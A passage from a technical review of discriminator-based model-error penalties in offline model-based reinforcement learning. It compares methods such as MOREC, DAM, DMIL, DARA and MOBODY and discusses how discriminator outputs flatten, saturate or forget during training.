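The clearest demonstration uses a simulated refrigerator. The state is the temperature, the action is the compressor's power, and the goal is to hold the temperature at −1°C. At each step, the temperature falls by the compressor's power and rises by 2% of the difference from the 15°C room, or 8% when the door is open. The dataset contains 2,000 interactions from a noisy controller that applies more power at higher temperatures.

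Luo and colleagues found that a policy trained on filtered rollouts had a return of −78, with an average temperature error of 0.39°C. A policy trained on unfiltered rollouts had a return of −640, with an average error of 3.20°C. It did worse than the controller that collected the data, which had a return of −270. Across the whole range of temperatures and actions, filtering cut the model's average error from 0.226 to 0.127. With only the last discriminator, the error was 0.141, so averaging across discriminators contributed a small part of the improvement.

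A variant called MOREC-MU also used PPO to update the dynamics model so that the current policy's rollouts received higher dynamics reward. Its return was −74, slightly better than filtering alone, but Luo and colleagues tested it only on the refrigerator task.

Generalising is easy in this setting because, for a given door position, one linear rule determines the next temperature everywhere. A discriminator that learns the rule near the data can apply it far away. A robot's dynamics, by contrast, change abruptly when a foot touches the ground. The experiment also compares the filter with no protection, since Luo and colleagues don't mention using an uncertainty penalty there.

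The benchmark comparisons do include penalties. NeoRL uses the same kinds of simulated robot as D4RL but has narrower data. The nine tasks here cover three robots, each with three levels of data quality.

| Method | D4RL average, 12 tasks | NeoRL average, 9 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| MOPO | 70.3 | 28.5 |
| MOPO with MOREC's filter | 83.7 | 70.3 |
| MOBILE | 80.0 | 60.7 |
| MOBILE with MOREC's filter | 82.8 | 76.4 |

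On D4RL, the filter raised MOPO's score on all twelve tasks, although hopper medium and hopper medium-expert account for nearly half of the gain. It helped MOBILE less, raising its score on nine tasks and lowering it on three. The filter seems to add less on D4RL when the penalty is already good. On NeoRL, where narrow data leaves more room for model error, it helped both methods substantially.

Tuning may explain part of these gains. Luo and colleagues tuned the filtered MOPO's penalty weight for each D4RL dataset, and they searched for NeoRL weights from scratch because there were no defaults. On NeoRL's hopper medium task they settled on a weight of 20, ten times their starting value, and the filtered MOPO scored 83.5 while plain MOPO scored 1.0. They describe this search only for MOREC, so the baseline may not have been tuned the same way.

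The filter's benefit is less certain on a robotic hand that manipulates a pen. MOBILE scored 74.3 with the filter and 69.0 without it on one dataset. On a smaller dataset of human demonstrations, it scored 37.3 with the filter and 30.1 without it, while the model-free method EDAC scored 52.1. The reported uncertainties for the filtered method are 14 to 19 points.

### What the ablations separate

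Luo and colleagues also removed the filter from MOREC with MOPO and kept every other setting the same. They tested this on halfcheetah, where episodes never end early and model errors can build up for the full 100 steps.

| Halfcheetah dataset | With the filter | Filter removed | Plain MOPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| random | 51.6 | 38.4 | 38.5 |
| medium | 82.3 | 44.2 | 73.0 |
| medium-replay | 76.5 | 73.3 | 72.1 |
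| medium-expert | 112.1 | 80.4 | 90.8 |

Removing the filter from MOREC lowers its score by 22 points on average, but with the filter it scores only 12 points higher than plain MOPO. The unfiltered version does worse than MOPO because it still runs 100-step rollouts, which MOPO avoids. The ablation is therefore good evidence that long rollouts need a filter, but it overstates MOREC's advantage over a method with short rollouts.

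The model's errors show the same pattern. On halfcheetah medium, the largest one-step error in each rollout averaged 3.3 with the filter and about 305,000 without it. Errors exploded similarly without the filter on the random and medium-expert datasets. On hopper medium, the average was 0.53 with the filter and already small without it, at 0.58.

These results do not show how much of the benefit comes from choosing better candidates and how much from stopping early. Stopping may matter more on halfcheetah, where the dynamics reward sometimes ranks the model's wrong prediction above the true next state. Luo and colleagues think the reward still works there because it is low for large errors, which ends the rollout in time. A useful control would be 100-step rollouts that stop when ensemble disagreement is high, as in MOReL. Without it, it is unclear whether the method needs a discriminator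 or only a stopping rule.

The extra memory and training time are modest on these tasks. The 40 stored discriminators take up about 37 megabytes, and policy training on halfcheetah medium took 12% longer per epoch. Luo and colleagues warn that memory could become a problem with larger states and actions.

### Importance weights along a rollout

A discriminator can also correct the estimated return directly. In Haghgoo, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Discriminator Augmented Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the method, called DAM, uses importance sampling: it draws samples from one distribution and reweights them so that their average matches another. For DAM, the samples are rollouts in the model and the target is the real environment. The discriminator trains on the model's predictions at real state-action pairs, so w = D/(1 − D) estimates T/T̂, the ratio of the true dynamics to the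 model's. DAM multiplies each reward by the product of the ratios on the steps before it:

J_real = E_model[r₁ + w₁r₂ + w₁w₂r₃ + …].

(Discounting is omitted here.) With exact ratios, the estimate is unbiased for any model that gives nonzero probability to every transition that can really happen. The discriminator must do more than rank transitions correctly, because errors in the ratios multiply. If it overstates every ratio by 10%, the weight is 6.7 times too large after 20 steps.

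Even with exact ratios, the weighted estimate can have high variance. In the Gaussian example, the average squared weight under the model is e^0.25, or 1.28, for one step. If every step has an independent error of this kind, the average squared weight after 20 steps is e^5, or 148. By the usual rule of thumb, 1,000 weighted rollouts then give an estimate about as precise as seven unweighted ones would. A few rollouts with very large weights dominate the estimate, even though the error on each step is small.

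Importance weights also cannot recover outcomes that the model never generates. If the model always predicts that the leaping robot lands running, the correct weight for that prediction is 0, which removes all rewards after the leap from the estimate. The estimated return happens to be right when a fall earns nothing. If a fall earned a reward of -10, the estimate would omit that penalty because no rollout would contain a fall. The average weight can help detect this problem, because it should be 1 when the model covers every real outcome, and here it drops to 0.

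The pseudocode for DAM has a sigmoid where the derivation has an exponential, which would make each weight D instead of D/(1 − D). With a perfect model, the weight would then halve at every step, falling to about 0.001 after ten. The pseudocode refers to the equation with the exponential, so the sigmoid is probably a misprint.

Haghgoo and colleagues also fit the model differently to reduce the variance. When returns are non-negative, the variance is lowest if trajectories are sampled in proportion to their real probability times their return. They therefore train the model by maximum likelihood, weighting each trajectory by its return. The resulting model is deliberately optimistic, and the discriminator has to correct it.

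Their tests use two driving tasks. In IcyRoad, a car may swerve to either side above a certain speed. In Intersection, an oncoming car turns left or right with equal probability. They tried a Gaussian model, which can represent only one cluster of outcomes, and a mixture model, which can represent several.

| Average return | IcyRoad, Gaussian | IcyRoad, mixture | Intersection, Gaussian | Intersection, mixture |
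|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, no correction | 0.71 | 5.34 | 62.67 | 29.58 |
| Discriminator correction only | 4.88 | 3.30 | 87.79 | 60.18 |
| Return-weighted model only | 0.86 | 4.55 | 31.40 | 31.30 |
| Both | 2.32 | 7.94 | 46.76 | 97.72 |

The discriminator correction alone improved three of the four cases. Using both components worked best with the mixture model, but adding return weighting to the correction made results worse with the Gaussian model. Each cell had only three training runs, and some standard errors are large. DAM also collects new data between rounds of training, so its model and discriminator can learn from a bad plan, which an offline method cannot do.

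### Weighting examples for imitation

*Discriminator-Guided Model-Based Offline Imitation Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) applies the weights to single examples, which avoids the product over a whole trajectory. Its method, DMIL, learns from a small set of expert demonstrations without rewards, supplemented with rollouts from the learned policy and model. The discriminator distinguishes the demonstrations from the rollouts. Its inputs are the state, the action, the policy's log-probability for the action and the model's log-probability for the next state. A low output can therefore mean a wrong prediction by the model, an action unlike the expert's, or both.

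After DMIL's correction, the policy minimises

−E_expert[(α − 1/D)·ln π(a|s)] − E_rollout[(1/(1 − D))·ln π(a|s)],

where π is the policy and α is a weight of at least 1 on the original imitation loss. The dynamics model's loss has the same form. Rollout examples with D = 0.1 get a weight of 1.11, and those with D = 0.9 get a weight of 10. This is the same 1/(1 − D) as in MOREC's selection rule at κ = 1. It never falls below 1, so even an obviously false transition still influences the policy.

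The expert's coefficient, α − 1/D, turns negative when D is below 1/α, and training then pushes the policy away from the expert's action. Limiting D to between 0.1 and 0.9 would keep both 1/D and 1/(1 − D) between 1.11 and 10, so any α above 10 would keep the coefficient positive. The formula comes from a min-max problem in which the policy and model are trained to raise the discriminator's loss, but Zhang and colleagues replace the exact optimality condition with a simpler one, so the weights are best seen as a heuristic motivated by the derivation.

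DMIL's advantage is largest when data is scarce. The table gives normalised scores with 2% of D4RL's expert datasets, averaged over three training runs.

| Task | Plain imitation | Best alternative | DMIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| hopper | 53.5 | 88.2 | 108.5 |
| halfcheetah | 23.6 | 57.5 | 76.9 |
| walker2d | 58.3 | 86.7 | 105.6 |

With the full datasets, plain imitation scores 92.0 on halfcheetah and 107.4 on walker2d, within two points of DMIL. These results support using a discriminator to decide how much to trust synthetic demonstrations. They are weaker evidence that this works for policies trained to maximize reward, because imitation does not push the policy toward states where the model overestimates the reward.

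### Two classifiers, one reward correction

DARC and DARA address transitions that are wrong for a different reason, which is that they come from another environment. For example, a simulator (the source) may provide plenty of data while the real robot (the target) provides little. Eysenbach and colleagues introduced DARC, which uses two classifiers, in 2021 for learners that can still interact with an environment. *DARA* (Liu, Zhang and Wang, 2022) applies the two-classifier idea to fixed datasets.

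One classifier takes the whole transition and outputs D_sas, the probability that it came from the target. The other takes only the state and action and outputs D_sa. Writing logit(D) for the log-odds, the corrected reward for a source transition is

r̃ = r + η·[logit D_sas(s, a, s') − logit D_sa(s, a)].

For ideal classifiers, the bracket equals ln(T_target/T_source), the log ratio of the two dynamics. The log-odds of D_sas contain both the occupancy ratio and the dynamics ratio, and subtracting the log-odds of D_sa removes the occupancy ratio. The subtraction also removes any shift from unequal amounts of source and target data, if both classifiers train on the same mix.

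In the earlier example of cancelling factors, the source makes a next state ten times too likely, but D_sas is still 0.5, so its log-odds are 0. The target data contains that state-action pair ten times as often as the source data, so D_sa is 10/11, or 0.91, and its log-odds are 2.30. Subtracting the second log-odds from the first gives −2.30, or ln(1/10), which is the correct log ratio for the dynamics. With η = 0.1, the reward falls by 0.23.

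Liu and colleagues derive the correction by assuming that a trajectory is optimal with probability proportional to exp(total reward/η). Estimating that probability for the target from source trajectories gives a lower bound that includes the log ratio at every step. The correction is positive when the next state is more likely in the target than in the source, but its average over the source's next states is −η times the Kullback-Leibler divergence between source and target dynamics. The correction is zero when the dynamics match, whereas MOAN's reversed penalty is 1 per step for a perfect model.

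The same formula could correct rollouts from a learned model, with the model as the source and the recorded data as the target. But if the rollouts contain a leap and the dataset does not, both ideal outputs are 0 and both log-odds are minus infinity. The correction is then the difference between two extrapolations. Trained classifiers might give log-odds of −9 and −6, which produce a penalty of 3η, or −6 and −9, which produce a bonus of 3η.

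For their main D4RL tests, Liu and colleagues changed the robots' body mass to create source data and kept 10% of the original data as the target. They added the correction to six offline algorithms. On the eight hopper and walker2d datasets, it raised the average score of CQL, a model-free method, from 32.2 to 44.2, compared with 55.0 for CQL with all the target data. It raised MOPO's average from 3.9 to 8.7, far below the 30.7 that MOPO reached with all the target data.

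The correction needs no rewards from the target environment, which is useful on physical robots. Liu and colleagues trained policies for a four-legged robot on simulated data and ran them on the real robot among obstructive stairs. With the correction, the average distance per episode rose from 0.85 to 1.35 for policies trained on the medium dataset, and also rose for those trained on the two other datasets.

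### The objection from MOBODY

*MOBODY* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) argues that penalising or discarding mismatched transitions confines the policy to regions where the source and target environments behave alike. If the best behaviour in the target lies outside those regions, the policy has little data to learn it from. The paper also points out that DARA's log ratio can become ill-defined when the source and target dynamics barely overlap, which destabilises training.

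Their method, MOBODY, learns the target's dynamics from both datasets. It assumes that reaching the same next state may take different actions in the two environments, so the model has a separate action encoder for each. The rest of the model is shared, so it can still use source data to learn how the robot moves. The policy then trains on rollouts from the target model.

Guo and colleagues tested this on four simulated robots, multiplying gravity or friction by 0.1, 0.5, 2 or 5 in the target. The source dataset had 1 million transitions and the target dataset 5,000. Averaged over the 32 settings, MOBODY scored 44.6, DARA scored 27.8, and IQL, a model-free method trained on the combined data without any correction, scored 28.2. The difference between MOBODY and DARA was especially large for some severe changes. With walker2d's gravity multiplied by 5, MOBODY scored 46.1 and DARA 5.4, though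 MOBODY's standard deviation over three runs was 20.7.

DARA's failure to beat IQL is a serious result, but the conditions were harsher than in its original tests. The source data outnumbered the target data by 200 to 1, up from about 10 to 1, and the most extreme changes were large enough that the two environments' next states might hardly overlap. Both differences make the classifiers' log-odds less reliable. Guo and colleagues still use the correction in MOBODY, which applies DARA's formula to the source data before adding it to the target data and model rollouts, and subtracts a MOPO-style uncertainty penalty from the rollouts' rewards.

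The objection to avoiding mismatched regions applies less directly to a learned model of a single environment. MOBODY can go beyond the low-shift regions because it has a second dataset and an assumption about how the two environments are related. If a standard offline dataset contains no leaps, the model has no other information about how a leap ends, and avoiding leaps may be the best the policy can do.

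## How training makes the output flat, saturated or forgetful

The ideal output formula assumes perfect training, and real training can make the output a worse signal in three ways. When the dynamics model becomes accurate, the output flattens towards 0.5 and stops ranking transitions. When real and generated transitions are easy to tell apart, the output saturates near 0 or 1 and no longer reflects the size of an error. When the model keeps changing, the discriminator can stop detecting the errors that earlier versions made. MOAN is at risk of all three problems because it trains its discriminator against a changing model and then uses the final discriminator as a penalty.

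### Flat: when the model matches the data

*Calibrating Energy-based Generative Adversarial Networks* (Dai, Almahairi and colleagues, 2017) explains why the discriminator's output has to flatten. A generator that matches the data can keep matching it only if the discriminator rates every sample in the data as equally real. If some samples were rated higher, training would push the generator towards them and away from the data distribution.

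MOAN also trains its dynamics model with a likelihood loss, but this doesn't change the conclusion. At the true dynamics, the likelihood loss is at its minimum and its gradient is zero, so a discriminator that still scored some transitions higher than others would still move the model.

A flat output at recorded state-action pairs is acceptable in itself, because accurate predictions need no penalty. But any remaining differences in D at those pairs come mostly from training noise. If D varies between 0.45 and 0.55, the reversed MOAN penalty varies between 1.05 and 0.95, and the policy learns to seek the lower penalties even though the differences are mostly noise.

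In the analysis by Dai and colleagues, the optimal discriminator may score an impossible sample as high as a real one, but never higher, because the generator would then start producing such samples. This limit doesn't apply to the robot's leap, because MOAN's model never generates it during training.

Researchers in anomaly detection met this problem early. They train a generative adversarial network (GAN) on normal data alone and hope that its discriminator will give low outputs to anything abnormal. *Anomaly Detection via Minimum Likelihood Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) reports that this works only for a while. Early in training, the generator's outputs are nearly random, so the discriminator draws a loose boundary far from the data. The boundary tightens as the generator improves, but once the generator matches the data, D approaches 0.5 and detection gets worse. *ALGAN* (2022)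 also reports that GANs trained only on normal data are poor at distinguishing anomalies.

*Anomaly detection with Wasserstein GAN* (2018) quotes the inventor of GANs warning that the discriminator is "not a generalized detector of weird things". The discriminator compares the data with one other distribution, the generator's, so it can be expected to detect only anomalies that resemble the generator's outputs.

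*Old is Gold* (Zaheer, Lee and colleagues, 2020) tracked how well a discriminator detected anomalies during training on Ped2, a set of surveillance videos. The training videos show only people walking, while the test videos also contain bicycles, skateboards and vehicles. A generator reconstructs small patches of each frame, and the discriminator scores the reconstructions. The AUC, which is the probability that a frame with an anomaly gets a more suspicious score than a normal frame, swung widely between consecutive passes through the training data. This makes it hard to know when to stop training. Stopping at a peak requires labelled anomalies, and an offline learner has no labelled model errors outside its dataset.

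Their remedy uses a copy of the generator saved after the first pass. After normal training, they freeze both generators and train the discriminator for another 75 iterations. Real images and the finished generator's reconstructions count as good examples. The bad examples are the old generator's poor reconstructions and artificial anomalies, which they make by averaging two poor reconstructions and passing the result through the finished generator.

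| Training of the discriminator | AUC on Ped2 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 92.9% |
| Second phase, without artificial anomalies | 95.1% |
| Second phase, artificial anomalies not passed through the finished generator | 88.5% |
| Full second phase | 98.1% |

The full method also gave steady results whichever pass the second phase started from. This is good evidence that old negatives help, although the swings could come from the general instability of adversarial training as well as from flattening. The third row shows that badly chosen negatives can be worse than none.

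The method would have to change to estimate model error, because it labels the finished generator's outputs as good. Applied unchanged to a dynamics model, it would label the model's current mistakes as good too. Saved copies of the dynamics model could still supply extra negatives with almost no extra work, as long as the current model's predictions are also labelled as negatives.

Han, Chen and Liu (2020), in *GAN Ensemble for Anomaly Detection*, dispute that discriminators really end up flat. A dataset is a finite set of points, while the generator's distribution is continuous, so the two never match exactly. They prove a result for the Wasserstein GAN, whose discriminator has an unbounded output that can't change faster than the distance between inputs. At any point x that the generator can produce, the optimal score is

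D*(x) = max_i [D*(x_i) − ‖x − x_i‖],

where the x_i are the training samples. The score therefore falls with distance from the data. That could help detect out-of-distribution transitions, but it isn't a measure of model error, because a perfect prediction that lands between two recorded points also loses score.

Han and colleagues recommend training several generators and discriminators together and averaging their anomaly scores. Using three of each often gave a large improvement. Single models can be erratic. The AUC of one baseline, EGBAD, ranged from 0.298 to 0.782 depending on which handwritten digit it was detecting, and averaged 0.496, which is chance level. However, these methods typically combine the discriminator's internal features with a reconstruction error, so the results are weak evidence about the raw output alone.

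Dai and colleagues prevent flattening by changing the training objective. They replace the classifier with an unbounded cost function and reward the generator for entropy, meaning spread-out samples. At the optimum, the entropy reward balances the discriminator's effect on the generator, so the discriminator can still assign different costs to different samples, and its cost equals the negative log density of the data plus a constant. Adding the entropy term to an ordinary GAN does not have this effect.

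Their main computational burden is estimating the generator's entropy, since their generator has no explicit density. A Gaussian dynamics model doesn't need this estimate because its entropy follows directly from its predicted variances. But the learned cost would be comparable only between next states for the same state and action (s, a). Adding any function of (s, a) to the cost changes its average over real and generated transitions equally, so training can't determine that function. The method might help to choose among candidate next states, as MOREC does, but it wouldn't give a penalty that can be compared across the steps of a rollout.

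### Saturated: when the classes separate too easily

A classifier can label nearly every example correctly without learning the density ratio. Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, call this the density-chasm problem. In their experiments, classifiers usually estimated ratios well when the KL divergence between the two distributions was below about 20 nats, and often very badly above that. A divergence of 20 nats means that the natural log of the density ratio averages 20 on samples from the first distribution.

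They traced the cause to sample size, using two one-dimensional Gaussians with standard deviations of 1 and one millionth. Their classifier had one parameter, could represent the true ratio exactly and was easy to optimise by grid search. With 10,000 samples, the best fit was still far from the truth, and each tenfold increase in data reduced the error by only roughly the same absolute amount. By the standard formula, the divergence between these Gaussians is only about 13 nats, so 20 nats is a rough guide and not a safe limit.

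In *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation*, Choi, Liao and Ermon (2021) found that a classifier's log ratios were noticeably inaccurate at an even smaller divergence of 9 nats. The two distributions were two-dimensional Gaussians centred at (0, 0) and (3, 3), each with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction.

Their explanation uses a simpler case, with one-dimensional, unit-variance Gaussians centred at m and −m. The true log ratio is 2mx, which logistic regression can represent exactly. But if every sample from one distribution is positive and every sample from the other is negative, a steeper line always fits better, so no finite slope is optimal. The number of samples needed to avoid this grows exponentially with m². At m = 5, a million samples from each distribution will separate completely more often than not, although the true slope is only 10. When the samples separate, the fitted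 slope depends on how long training ran and on whatever limits the weights.

### A worked example on HalfCheetah

HalfCheetah has 17 state dimensions, and small errors in each of them add up. Suppose the true next-state distribution and the model's are Gaussians with the same standard deviations, and the model's mean is wrong by 1.5 of these in every dimension. The KL divergence is

17 × 1.5²/2 ≈ 19 nats,

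which is already at the edge of the chasm. The table gives the same calculation for other errors, ignoring the reward. The typical D is the ideal discriminator's median output on the model's predictions.

| Error per dimension, in predicted standard deviations | KL divergence (nats) | Ideal accuracy | Total variation distance | Typical ideal D on a prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 58% | 0.16 | 0.48 |
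| 0.5 | 2.1 | 85% | 0.70 | 0.11 |
| 1.0 | 8.5 | 98% | 0.96 | 0.0002 |
| 1.5 | 19.1 | 99.9% | 0.998 | 5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 3.0 | 76.5 | almost 100% | almost 1 | 6 × 10⁻³⁴ |

The reversed MOAN penalty is 1.41 in each of the last three rows, so a policy trained with it is penalized equally for errors of 1 and 3 standard deviations. The ideal log-odds for these errors still differ, at −8.5 and −76.5 respectively, but a trained classifier estimates such values badly. If the required sample size grows like e raised to the divergence, a divergence of 19 nats requires about 200 million transitions, while most D4RL locomotion datasets have 2 million or fewer.

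MOPO's lower bound uses total variation distance, which also saturates, so a penalty that ignores the size of large errors can still satisfy the bound. But whether an error counts as large depends on the predicted standard deviation. If the model predicts a joint angle with a standard deviation of 0.001 radians, an error of 1.5 standard deviations is less than a tenth of a degree. The policy receives the same penalty for that error as for a fall that the model failed to predict.

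### Near-deterministic physics against a Gaussian model

A model can fall into the chasm even if its mean prediction is exactly right. In a simulated robot, the state and action almost completely determine the next state, while a Gaussian model spreads its predictions around the mean. If the model's mean is correct but its standard deviation is ten times the true one, each dimension adds ln 10 − 0.495, or 1.81 nats, to the KL divergence, and 17 dimensions add 31 nats. For a model Gaussian of any fixed width, the divergence grows without limit and the total variation distance approaches 1 as the true standard deviation shrinks to zero.

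Arjovsky and Bottou made the general version of this argument for GANs in 2017. If the real data lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the surrounding space and the generated data rarely touch it, a perfect discriminator exists, though training may not find it. The discriminator may be able to recognise a wrong next state without knowing the dynamics better than the model does. For example, dynamics models usually add independent noise to each dimension, so a predicted joint angle may not quite fit the predicted joint speed, and a small network could learn to detect the mismatch.

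Adversarial training may not fix this. The adversarial part of MOAN's model loss is ln(1 − D), and its slope with respect to the log-odds is −D. When D is close to 0, the slope is also close to 0, so the dynamics model gets almost no adversarial signal about how to make its predictions more realistic.

### Breaking the gap into smaller steps

The remedy from Rhodes and colleagues is the chain of intermediate distributions mentioned earlier, which replaces one easy classification with several harder ones. They create these distributions, called waymarks, by blending real and generated samples in changing proportions. Multiplying the estimated ratios between neighbours gives the ratio they want:

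p/q = (p/m₁) × (m₁/m₂) × … × (m_K/q),

where m₁ to m_K are the densities of the waymarks. In the HalfCheetah example, suppose three waymarks divide the shift of 1.5 standard deviations into four equal steps. The divergence depends on the square of the shift, so each step has a sixteenth of the original 19 nats, or about 1.2. A classifier can handle that comfortably.

On the pair of one-dimensional Gaussians, this telescoping method recovered the true ratio almost exactly from the same 10,000 samples. It also estimated mutual information (a measure of dependence between variables) above 30 nats, where earlier estimators failed. For a dynamics model, the natural version would keep the state and action fixed and blend only the next states, much as Rhodes and colleagues hold one variable fixed when they estimate mutual information. The method requires a search over the number and spacing of the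 waymarks, and it requires several classifiers, although these can share most of one network.

Srivastava objects that telescoping creates its own distribution shift. Each classifier trains on two neighbouring waymarks, but the final product uses its output at real and generated samples, which may lie far from both. In a one-dimensional test with three waymarks, all four classifiers were accurate on their own training distributions but inaccurate elsewhere, so the product was wrong. Rhodes and colleagues had acknowledged the mismatch but saw no harm from it in their experiments, perhaps because their classifiers shared parameters. The objection is serious for a reward penalty because policy rollouts can move away from all the training distributions at once.

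Srivastava's own remedy is the multi-class classifier described earlier. If h₁ and h₂ are its final scores for the real and generated classes, then with equal class weights

ln(p/q) = h₁ − h₂.

The formula holds wherever any class has positive density, and the network trains on examples from all the classes together. In the one-dimensional test, it was enough to add a single class of examples drawn from a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails.

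Mixing uniform noise into the negatives, as in the earlier approach, changes the ratio between real and generated transitions. Giving the noise its own class keeps that ratio intact, and comparing the real class with the noise class gives a separate estimate of how much real data is nearby. When the output is neutral between real and generated, this estimate would help distinguish a model that matches the data from a region with little real data. The method needs suitable extra distributions, which are probably harder to find in higher dimensions. It also does not prevent flattening, since the real and generated scores still become equal when the model matches the data.

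Choi and colleagues instead train a normalising flow, an invertible network, to map the real and generated samples together into a standard Gaussian, and then run the classifier on the mapped samples. Because the map is invertible, it changes neither the density ratio at each point nor the divergence, which stays at 9 nats. The method still improved the estimated ratios in the two-dimensional case, and this improvement must come from giving the classifier an easier shape to learn. Srivastava makes a similar criticism and found that the method didn't work well on the problems he tested.

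A recent alternative, *Flow-Based Density Ratio Estimation for Intractable Distributions with Applications in Genomics*, uses no classifier. It trains one flow model that takes a condition as input, then computes how the log ratio between two conditions changes as a sample moves from data to noise. The method needs a simulation for every sample it scores. Its derivation also assumes that both distributions cover the same region, and near-deterministic physics comes close to violating that assumption. A simpler difficulty is that a Gaussian dynamics model's density is already known, so the only unknown in the ratio is the density of the true dynamics. Anyone who could estimate that density accurately would use the estimate as the dynamics model.

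### Weight decay, label smoothing and calibration

Simpler remedies limit the output directly. Weight decay, which penalises large network weights, stops the slope from growing without limit on separated data, but it can also hide real differences. *Toward Asymptotic Optimality* (Ebihara, Miyagawa and colleagues, 2023) tested classifiers that accumulate evidence over a sequence of observations, using sequences of 50 points drawn from two 128-dimensional Gaussians with known density ratios. The estimates levelled off when the true log ratios were large. Stronger weight decay increased the error in every network tested, and layer normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values, did so in most.

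Raising the training set from 80,000 sequences to a million did not reduce the error, so this ceiling, unlike the density chasm, does not come from a shortage of data. Ebihara and colleagues replaced the bounded parts of their networks with unbounded ones, which helped when weight decay was small. Weight decay can therefore make an infinite log ratio finite, but the finite value may reflect the strength of the decay more than the size of the error.

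Label smoothing changes the training targets from 1 and 0 to 1 − η and η. The ideal output becomes

D = [(1 − η)p + ηq]/(p + q).

With η = 0.1, D stays between 0.1 and 0.9, the same range that DMIL imposes by clipping. A transition that is 100 times as likely under the model as in reality gets an output of 0.108, and one that is 10,000 times as likely gets 0.1001. The output no longer looks saturated, but a small amount of noise would hide the difference between these values. Inverting the formula recovers the ratio in principle, but it also magnifies the noise.

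A robotics experiment shows that this may achieve little by itself. In *TAD*, Zhu and Wang (2026) train a large robot-control model (the student) to behave like a better one (the teacher). A discriminator distinguishes recordings of the two, and its output is the student's reward.

| Setup | Discriminator accuracy | Student's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 26.2% |
| States and actions as input, 100 discriminator updates per step | about 0.998 | 25.4% |
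| 8 updates per step, lower learning rate, label smoothing | 0.7 to 0.8 | about 26% |
| Joint positions only, weight decay, stored student data, new reward formula | about 0.78 | 26.2% |
| Same discriminator recipe, higher learning rate for the student | – | 68.8% |

Reducing saturation didn't raise the success rate until Zhu and Wang also raised the student's learning rate. Saturation may still be harmful, because they never combined the saturated discriminator with the higher learning rate. They also changed several settings at once and appear to have trained each setup only once. The student could also practise in the simulator, which an offline policy cannot do. Still, as in the image experiment by Beltran-Velez and colleagues, the discriminator's accuracy was a poor guide to how useful its reward was.

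Post-hoc calibration corrects the discriminator's output without changing the discriminator. It uses held-out data to fit an increasing curve that maps the raw output to the observed share of real examples. The Metropolis-Hastings GAN, which uses density ratios to decide which generated samples to keep, relies on such a step. Calibration takes little compute and can fix a slope that is too steep or too shallow, but an increasing curve can't reorder transitions, so it can't restore a ranking that flattening has removed.

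Calibration also requires misclassified examples. In the HalfCheetah example with an error of 1.5 standard deviations, the ideal discriminator misclassifies one example in a thousand. A held-out set of 1,000 transitions, the size MOPO uses, would contain about one misclassified real transition, which is far too few to fit a curve. The correction also applies to data like the held-out set, where the recorded next states already show how large the model's error is. The penalty matters most on policy rollouts, where there are no real outcomes to calibrate against.

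### Forgetful: when the negatives keep moving

As the dynamics model improves, its early, crude predictions disappear from the discriminator's training data. Neural networks tend to lose what they learned from examples that no longer appear, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (Luo, Cao and Yu, 2022) describes the consequences for adversarial imitation methods such as GAIL.

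At each step, the discriminator trains against the current policy. By the end, it can distinguish the expert from a nearly expert policy, but perhaps no longer from a random one. The final discriminator is reliable only for policies similar to those from late in training. A new policy that uses it as a reward starts out behaving randomly, so it can get wrong rewards from the first step.

MOAN reuses its final discriminator in much the same way. Late in stage 1, the discriminator's negatives are predictions from a nearly finished model. In stage 2, the policy may visit states where that model is as inaccurate as it was early in training. Those errors could resemble the early negatives more than the late ones, and the discriminator may no longer detect them.

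Luo, Cao and Yu address this problem with DARL, an algorithm that builds the reward from an ensemble of discriminators saved during training. They tested it on four simulated robot tasks in which the dynamics changed between learning the reward and using it. They report that the learned reward agreed better with the true reward than those from competing methods did, and that policies trained on it earned higher returns.

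Only one of DARL's two components, the saved discriminators, is useful for a model-error penalty. The other removes information about the next state from the discriminator's inputs so that the reward will work under different dynamics, but a penalty for wrong dynamics needs that information. Because DARL's results come from both components together, they don't show how much the saved discriminators contribute by themselves.

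MOREC applies the same idea to dynamics by averaging the outputs of 40 saved copies of the discriminator, but averaging dilutes the signal when only a few copies detect an error. Suppose one early copy outputs 0 for a crude error and the other 39 output 0.5. The average is 0.4875, which is above the 0.45 at which MOREC stops a rollout. Four copies would have to output 0 before the rollout stopped. Taking the lowest output instead would catch an error that only one copy detects, but a false alarm from any one copy could also stop the rollout.

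The other option is replay, which stores old negatives and keeps training a single discriminator on them. It uses memory for samples instead of networks. Zhu and Wang store only the latest four batches, mainly to avoid overfitting to one batch, and such a short history would do little to keep the discriminator from forgetting early errors. A longer history changes what D measures, because the generated density q becomes an average over all the stored versions of the model. The current model may then lose reward for mistakes that only earlier versions made. But the older predictions are also more spread out, so they give the discriminator negatives further from the real next states and keep its output from flattening completely. None of MOAN's negatives contains a leap, however, so replaying all of them would not supply one.

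## How policies and models exploit the discriminator

A discriminator's accuracy is an average over a fixed set of transitions, but policy training changes which transitions the policy visits. Training moves the policy towards whatever earns the most reward after the penalty, including transitions where the penalty is too small. Yang and colleagues checked MOAN's penalty against the model's true error at random state-action pairs from the dataset. A good match on those pairs is weak evidence that the penalty will match the error on the pairs a trained policy chooses.

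A discriminator-based penalty can fail in four ways. The policy can learn to favor transitions with a high reward and a mistakenly low penalty. After adversarial training, the dynamics model's remaining errors can be mainly those its discriminator misses. A frozen discriminator can become outdated as the policy changes. And a rollout can drift into an impossible state through steps that each look real. The most direct evidence concerns outdated discriminators and comes from language models. Yang and colleagues did not test MOAN for any of these failures, so its vulnerability to them is inferred from its design, simple calculations and experiments on other systems.

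### How selection inflates a score

Suppose several candidates are equally good, and each gets a score equal to its true quality plus random noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores are right on average, but the highest of ten overstates the true quality by about 1.5, and the highest of a hundred by about 2.5, because the highest score is the one with the largest positive error.

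If the candidates differ in true quality, selecting the highest-scoring one helps, but its score still overestimates its quality. When true quality and the noise in the scores both have a standard deviation of 1, on average half of that candidate's apparent advantage is noise.

| Number of candidates | Overstatement if all are equally good | Overstatement if true quality varies as much as the noise | Real gain in the second case |
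|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
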